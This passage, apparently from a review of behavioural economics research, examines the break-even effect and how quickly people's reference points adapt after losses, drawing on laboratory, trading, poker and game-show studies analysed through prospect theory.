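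Neither version of the experiment is good evidence for loss convexity, because the lottery was favourable, returning about €1.17 on average for each €1 staked. With a value function that is linear on each side of the reference point and loss aversion of 2.25, each euro staked has a value of −0.88 at the start. After a paper loss, that value rises to +0.38, up to the stake at which a win would recover the loss. An open account and loss aversion are therefore enough to make the lottery attractive after a paper loss, even without convexity.

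### Why skewness matters

A positively skewed lottery, such as the die game, pairs a small chance of a large gain with a large chance of a smaller loss. Merkle and colleagues ran two further experiments, with 304 people in all, using symmetric and negatively skewed lotteries. In the die game, people had taken more risk after paper results than after realized ones, but in these experiments the difference was not significant after either gains or losses.

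A lottery that wins more often must pay less per win to keep the same average return. The table shows how this affects a person who is €2.67 down and can stake at most €2, with the average return held at the level of the die game.

| Chance of winning | Profit on a €1 stake | Stake needed to recover €2.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | €6.00 | €0.45 |
| 1 in 2 | €1.33 | €2.00 |
| 5 in 6 | €0.40 | €6.68, above the limit |

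If people take extra risk only when they could break even, the effect should weaken as the lottery's skewness falls. But three losses in a row are rare when the chance of winning is 5 in 6. A person who staked €0.90 each time, won twice and lost once would be only €0.18 down, and could recover that with a stake of €0.45. Many people with a small loss could still have broken even in such a lottery, so being unable to break even may not fully explain the null result.

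The straight-line model has a gap similar to the one in quasi-hedonic editing. Merkle and colleagues acknowledge that it does not imply a special preference for breaking even, because each euro recovered is worth the same until the loss is gone. To explain why full recovery is special, they cite evidence that people feel a burst of pleasure or pain when they close an account. Someone who expects that feeling at the end of the game has a reason to care whether the final balance is above or below zero.

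### Evidence from casinos, poker and trading

Studies outside the laboratory disagree about whether people take more risk after losing. Merkle and colleagues cite a 2020 study of casino gamblers by Meier and colleagues as evidence that people do. They also cite conflicting studies of futures traders, in which Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway found more risk taking after losses, while Frino and colleagues found less in a similar market.

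*Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses* reports that experienced players typically play less cautiously after losing a big pot, apparently in the hope of winning the money back. This is difficult to reconcile with Imas's distinction. The lost chips go to another player at once, so the loss looks realized, yet the players behave as though it were still open. A plausible explanation is that their account covers the whole session and closes only when they leave the table. But a researcher who infers the account from how people gamble cannot then use it to predict how they will gamble. Imas's experiment avoids this problem by fixing in advance when people pay their losses.

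### Planned and actual loss limits

People often intend to stop after a loss but then carry on. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2025) compared such intentions with behaviour. The 2023 version of the paper describes data on about 190,000 traders at an online brokerage that required a limit on both losses and gains for every new position. Most traders set limits that allowed smaller losses than gains, so they planned to sell losing positions early and hold winning ones for longer. But they tended to move the loss limit further away once they were losing, and to sell before reaching the gain limit when they were winning.

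The same pattern appeared in experiments with 2,621 people, who could accept or refuse fair, symmetric gambles, often in a long series. When participants had to set binding limits in advance, more than 80% of the plans allowed for larger gains than losses, and the average gain limit was over three times the loss limit. When participants decided round by round, they were more likely to stop after winning than after losing.

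Prospect theory can explain both why people make the plan and why they depart from it. Suppose each toss wins or loses $10, and a person plans to stop when $10 down or $30 up. Given enough rounds, the plan gives them a one-in-four chance of winning $30 and a three-in-four chance of losing $10. Each toss is symmetric, but the plan makes the overall gamble positively skewed, which appeals to people who give small probabilities extra weight. Heimer and colleagues take this explanation from earlier theoretical work by Nicholas Barberis.

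After the first toss, someone who is $10 down is in the same position as the card player at the end of the evening. With probabilities as weights, the 1992 formula again gives one more toss a higher value than stopping, so the person breaks the plan and continues. For someone who is $10 up, stopping has a value of 7.6 and another toss 7.0, so this person also breaks the plan, by stopping too soon. Both predictions assume that the account stays open from the first toss.

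These results are better evidence for loss convexity than the die game is, because loss aversion alone cannot make people prefer a fair gamble. Distorted decision weights can, however. The results also seem to conflict with the null result for symmetric lotteries, but Merkle and colleagues measured changes in stake size over four rounds, while Heimer and colleagues measured whether people kept playing a long series in which one win would often erase a recent loss.

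Some participants seem to have foreseen the problem, since more people started gambling when they could commit to their limits. But people were just as willing to start when their limits were not binding, and most then broke those limits.

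## Whether and how fast the reference point moves after a loss

The proposition in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper applies to people who have not adapted to a loss, but the paper gives no rate of adaptation. The rate matters because it affects how long people keep accepting gambles to break even. Suppose a person can toss a fair coin either to win back exactly what they have lost or to lose the same amount again. Under the 1992 value function, with outcomes weighted by their probabilities, they accept the toss only if they have adapted to less than about a third of the loss. With Imai and colleagues' average exponent of 0.71, the limit is about 69%. Smaller gambles remain attractive for longer. Under the 1992 function, someone who has lost $10 accepts a fair toss for $5 until they have adapted to about two thirds of the loss.

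### Rules for updating the reference point

Suppose an investor buys a share at $30 and expects it to rise to $33, but it falls to $24 and stays there. The table shows the investor's reference point under five possible rules.

| Rule | Just after the fall | After five periods at $24 |
|---|---|---|
| Present position | $24 | $24 |
| Earlier position (the purchase price) | $30 | $30 |
| Plain average of all prices so far | $27 | $25 |
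| Halfway from the old reference point to the latest price, each period | $27 | $24.19 |
| Recent expectations | $33 | $24, if the investor now expects no change |

If the reference point is the present position, the loss has no effect on the next gamble. If it is the purchase price, the break-even effect can last as long as the investor owns the share. If it is an average of past prices, either plain or weighted toward recent ones, the effect fades, quickly at first and then more slowly. *Why Do Investors Sell Losers?* (Lee, Kräussl and colleagues, 2010) traces the plain average to Helson's adaptation-level theory, in which people judge a stimulus against the average of earlier ones. Later researchers gave recent prices more weight because a plain average counts a loss from two years ago as much as one from two days ago.

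Kőszegi and Rabin propose that people measure outcomes against what they recently expected. In their theory, beliefs can change at once, but the reference point lags behind. Someone who learns that a long-expected $100 will not arrive immediately stops expecting it, yet still feels its absence as a loss five minutes later. People who buy a house or a share usually expect to make money, so the theory predicts that they will become risk seeking if their investment unexpectedly loses value. It also predicts that someone who buys a very risky share, knowing that they may well lose money, will be less willing to gamble to break even.

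### Estimates from feelings about prices

The most direct measurements of adaptation come from Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2006), in *Reference Point Adaptation*. They asked 141 finance students to imagine that a share bought for $30 had fallen to $24 a month later. The students then named the price that, after another month, would make them as sad as the first fall had. Their average answer was $21.49.

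If the value function keeps its shape, outcomes that make people equally sad are equally far below the reference point. The fall from $30 to $24 was a loss of $6, so $21.49 must also be $6 below the reference point to feel the same. The students' reference point must therefore have moved down to $27.49, a shift of $2.51, or 42% of the loss. Another 138 students imagined a rise to $36 and said that $40.24 would make them equally happy a month later, so their reference point had moved up by $4.24, or 71% of the $6 gain.

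With 42% of the loss absorbed, the 1992 function predicts that a person will narrowly refuse a fair toss to win back the whole $6, while an exponent of 0.71 predicts that they will accept. The 42% estimate may also be too low because, as Lee and colleagues point out, people tend to underestimate how quickly they will get over a bad event.

### Estimates from selling prices

Arkes and colleagues also ran a trading experiment with 100 students, who could win or lose real money. In one task, a share bought at $20 had fallen to $14, and a coin toss would move it to either $18 or $10. Each student named the lowest price they would accept to sell the share before the toss. The experimenters then drew a random offer between $10 and $18 and bought the share if the offer was at least as high as the student's price. Under these rules, students do best by naming what the share is worth to them.

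The researchers looked for the reference point R at which the student's price P would be exactly as good as the gamble:

v(P − R) = 0.5v(18 − R) + 0.5v(10 − R).

On average, students' reference points had moved down by $5.13 after the $6 loss, or 86% of it, and up by $5.75 after an equal gain. Real money does not explain why these estimates are so much higher than the first ones, because Arkes and colleagues found a shift of $5.49 after a $6 loss when they used a similar calculation with an imaginary share.

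The calculation is a more likely reason. Arkes and colleagues used 2.25 for loss aversion but set the exponent of the value function at 0.2, because larger exponents could not account for some of the prices students named. With that exponent, losing one cent hurts 28% as much as losing $6. The function is so steep at the reference point that the equation puts R within a few cents of almost any price a student names. An average adaptation of $5.13 therefore means little more than that a typical student asked for about $14.86.

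The table shows which reference points fit a price of $14.86 under other exponents. The equation usually has two solutions, one between the two possible final prices and one above both.

| Exponent | Lower solution | Share of loss absorbed | Higher solution | Share of loss absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $14.87 | 86% | $22.00 | None |
| 0.5 | $15.55 | 74% | $19.51 | 8% |
| 0.71 | $17.27 | 46% | $18.10 | 32% |
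| 0.88 | No solution | – | No solution | – |

These figures describe one typical price, and an average over all the students would differ somewhat. But they show that the estimate of 86% depends on both the exponent and the choice of the lower solution. With an exponent of 0.71, the same price implies adaptation of 46% or 32%, close to the 42% from the questionnaire. Arkes and colleagues repeated their analysis with an exponent of 0.5 and found an even larger difference between gains and losses, but that check doesn't test the level of adaptation.

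The selling prices can be interpreted without assuming an exponent for the value function. Students asked for about $14.86 for the losing share, whose average final price was $14, and about $25.74 for the winning share, whose average final price was $26. Both shares were about to rise or fall by $4, so students liked the same gamble better after a loss than after a gain. A value function that is convex for losses predicts this if people have not fully adapted to the earlier loss or gain. The losing share could not return to its $20 purchase price, so students took the extra risk without a chance to break even.

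### Slower adaptation to losses

Arkes and colleagues suggest that people adapt more slowly to losses because it feels better. Someone who moves their reference point down accepts the earlier loss as final, and any further loss then falls on the steepest part of the value function. They add the value of the part of the loss already absorbed to the value of the coming gamble. For the losing share, the 1992 function gives a total of −10.6 if the reference point stays at $20 and −13.0 if it drops to $14, and not adapting at all gives the highest total. For the winning share, absorbing $2 of the $6 gain gives the highest total.

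This reasoning predicts that people will adapt more to gains than to losses, but it gets the amounts wrong, because people clearly do adapt to losses. Arkes and colleagues reply that people adapt to losses because they cannot entirely ignore the current price. The reasoning also assumes that people would rather combine losses than feel them separately, but the people Thaler and Johnson questioned preferred to spread losses out.

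Arkes and colleagues also offer partial adaptation as an alternative to Thaler and Johnson's quasi-hedonic editing, because it needs only one reference point. But it does not explain why, after losing $30, more of Thaler and Johnson's students took the chance to win it all back than took the $9 coin flip. With the 1992 value function and probabilities as weights, the coin flip appeals to anyone who has adapted to less than about 80% of the loss, while the chance to win back $30 appeals only to people who have adapted to less than about 20%. At least as many students should therefore accept the coin flip as the chance to break even, however much adaptation varies among them. Using the 1992 decision weights changes the two limits but not this conclusion.

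### The influence of first and last prices

A share price usually moves many times between purchase and sale, so the reference point could depend on any of the prices along the way. These possible reference points are hard to separate in ordinary trading records, because a share at its highest price is also above its average price. In *Reference Point Formation Over Time*, Baucells, Weber and Welfens (2007) instead showed students a series of prices and asked at what selling price they would feel neither happy nor unhappy. They designed pairs of series that differed in only one feature, such as the purchase price or the highest price, to isolate that feature's effect.

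The purchase price and the current price had the most influence. The average of the prices in between had some influence, the highest price had a little and the lowest had almost none. The later published version, *Reference-Point Formation and Updating*, adds that the weights of the intermediate prices do not decay with age, so people do not update recursively. A recursive rule moves the old reference point part of the way to the latest price, as in the fourth row of the table of rules. If it moves halfway each time, the purchase price has only about 3% of the weight after five further prices. The students kept giving the purchase price a large weight, which would help the break-even effect survive a long run of small changes.

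Baucells and colleagues measured feelings about prices and did not offer a gamble. They also asked for only one answer, at the end of each series. Lee and colleagues object that a single answer cannot show how a person's reference point moves during the series.

### Size of the loss and time spent losing

Lee and colleagues followed 111 students at a Dutch university through up to ten periods of an investment game. Each student held one share, which lost between 5% and 40% of its value over one, three or five periods, stayed roughly level for a while and then fell again. Better results gave a student a higher chance of winning a €100 prize. After each period, students named the prices at which they would feel satisfied and would be willing to sell, then decided whether to hold or sell.

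The researchers treated a fall in these target prices as a fall in the reference point. Students adapted more when their total loss was larger and when they had been losing for longer, and adaptation was more strongly associated with the size of the loss than with its duration. A target price is an imperfect measure, though, since a student may lower it simply because they expect less from the share. The students who spent longest in a losing position had also chosen not to sell, and they may have differed from the others at the start.

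Neither adaptation nor time spent losing had a significant direct effect on selling. Among students who expected the share to fall further, those who had adapted least sold more often. The usual explanation of the break-even effect, that losses make people risk seeking until they adapt, predicts that the least adapted students would be the most reluctant to sell. Lee and colleagues explain the higher rate of selling with a value function that is convex for moderate losses but concave for large ones, so that a further fall becomes very painful to someone who still measures losses from the original price.

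### Which reference points people choose

In *Searching for the Reference Point*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020) tested six rules for how people set their reference point by having 139 students and employees of a Moldovan university make 70 choices between gambles. One in three participants played out a choice for real money, and the largest prizes were about a week's average salary. The researchers estimated that 30% of people used the status quo as their reference point. Another 30% used the largest amount they could be sure of getting, a rule called MaxMin. For example, someone choosing between an even chance of 100 or 0 and a gamble that pays 75 or 25 would take 25 as the reference point.

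Baillon and colleagues found that about 20% of people compared each gamble with its own possible outcomes, as in one version of Kőszegi and Rabin's theory. This share fell to 10% when the researchers assumed that people who used this rule did not distort probabilities. Another 6% used a gamble's expected value. The results therefore offer little support for reference points based on expectations, although the researchers did not test the version of the theory in which a person's preferred option becomes the reference point.

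None of the choices in the experiment followed a loss, so the results cannot show whether people who use the status quo as their reference point mean their position before or after the loss. But under MaxMin, the reference point for the card player who is 100 down is the best guaranteed result, which is to stop and remain 100 down. The last toss is then a chance to win or lose 100 from that point, and loss aversion leads the player to refuse it. If people use MaxMin as often after a loss as they did in this experiment, about three in ten would show no break-even effect, however recently they had lost.

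### How long adaptation takes

The available evidence gives no single figure for how long the reference point takes to move, partly because researchers have studied very different kinds of behaviour. *Deal or No Deal?* (Post, van den Assem and colleagues, 2008) comes closest to measuring gambling after a loss. Contestants in this television game own a case containing an unknown prize and learn more about it by opening other cases. Between rounds, a "bank" offers them money to stop. As Kőszegi and Rabin describe the results, contestants refused better offers after bad news in the last few rounds. This suggests that the reference point lags by at least a few rounds of a single show. But the contestants had lost only expected winnings, and Post and colleagues found that they also became less risk averse when things went better than expected.

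Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, found that cabdrivers work less when they have earned more that day. The effect is strong for recent earnings and gradually weakens for money earned earlier in the day. In the researchers' model, drivers work towards a target that adjusts during the day, but with a delay, when earnings differ from what they expected. This is evidence of how long people take to get used to unexpected earnings, but the drivers were deciding when to stop work, not whether to gamble.

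Smith (2018) found no clear lag in the reference point in a laboratory test reported in *Lagged Beliefs and Reference-Dependent Utility*. Students had either a 10% or a 70% chance of winning a water bottle. After the draw, winners named the lowest price at which they would sell it, and losers named the highest price they would pay. If earlier expectations still set the reference point, students with the higher chance should have valued the bottle more. The difference was small and not statistically significant, while owning the bottle raised its value considerably. Either the students' expectations never became their reference point, or the reference point had caught up by the time they named a price. Smith notes that Kőszegi and Rabin's theory does not specify how fast the reference point should adjust.

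An event such as a sale can also move the reference point, even when little time has passed. In one of their questionnaires, Arkes and colleagues added that the investor had sold the share at $24 and later bought it back at the same price. This leaves the investor's position unchanged but should close the old mental account. Students' adaptation rose from 42% to 51% of the loss, so even after a sale they had not adapted to about half of it. In the experiment with real money, a sale and repurchase raised adaptation to the loss from $5.13 to $5.55. But 10 to 25 minutes passed between the sale and the repurchase, so the delay could have caused the increase. With the imaginary share and the coin toss, the sale made no difference.

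The effect of a sale also varies between countries. In *Prospect Theory and Reference Point Adaptation*, Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2007) compared participants from the United States, China and Korea. People in all three countries adapted more to gains than to losses. Selling a share and immediately buying it back increased adaptation among the Americans but reduced it among the Asian participants. This difference is hard to explain if a sale just closes the account, an assumption that Imas's realization effect also relies on.

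Outside the laboratory, events that could move the reference point usually coincide with the passage of time. In Palomäki's data, online bettors showed no break-even effect from one day to the next, and by then they had both closed the day's account and had at least a night to get used to the loss.
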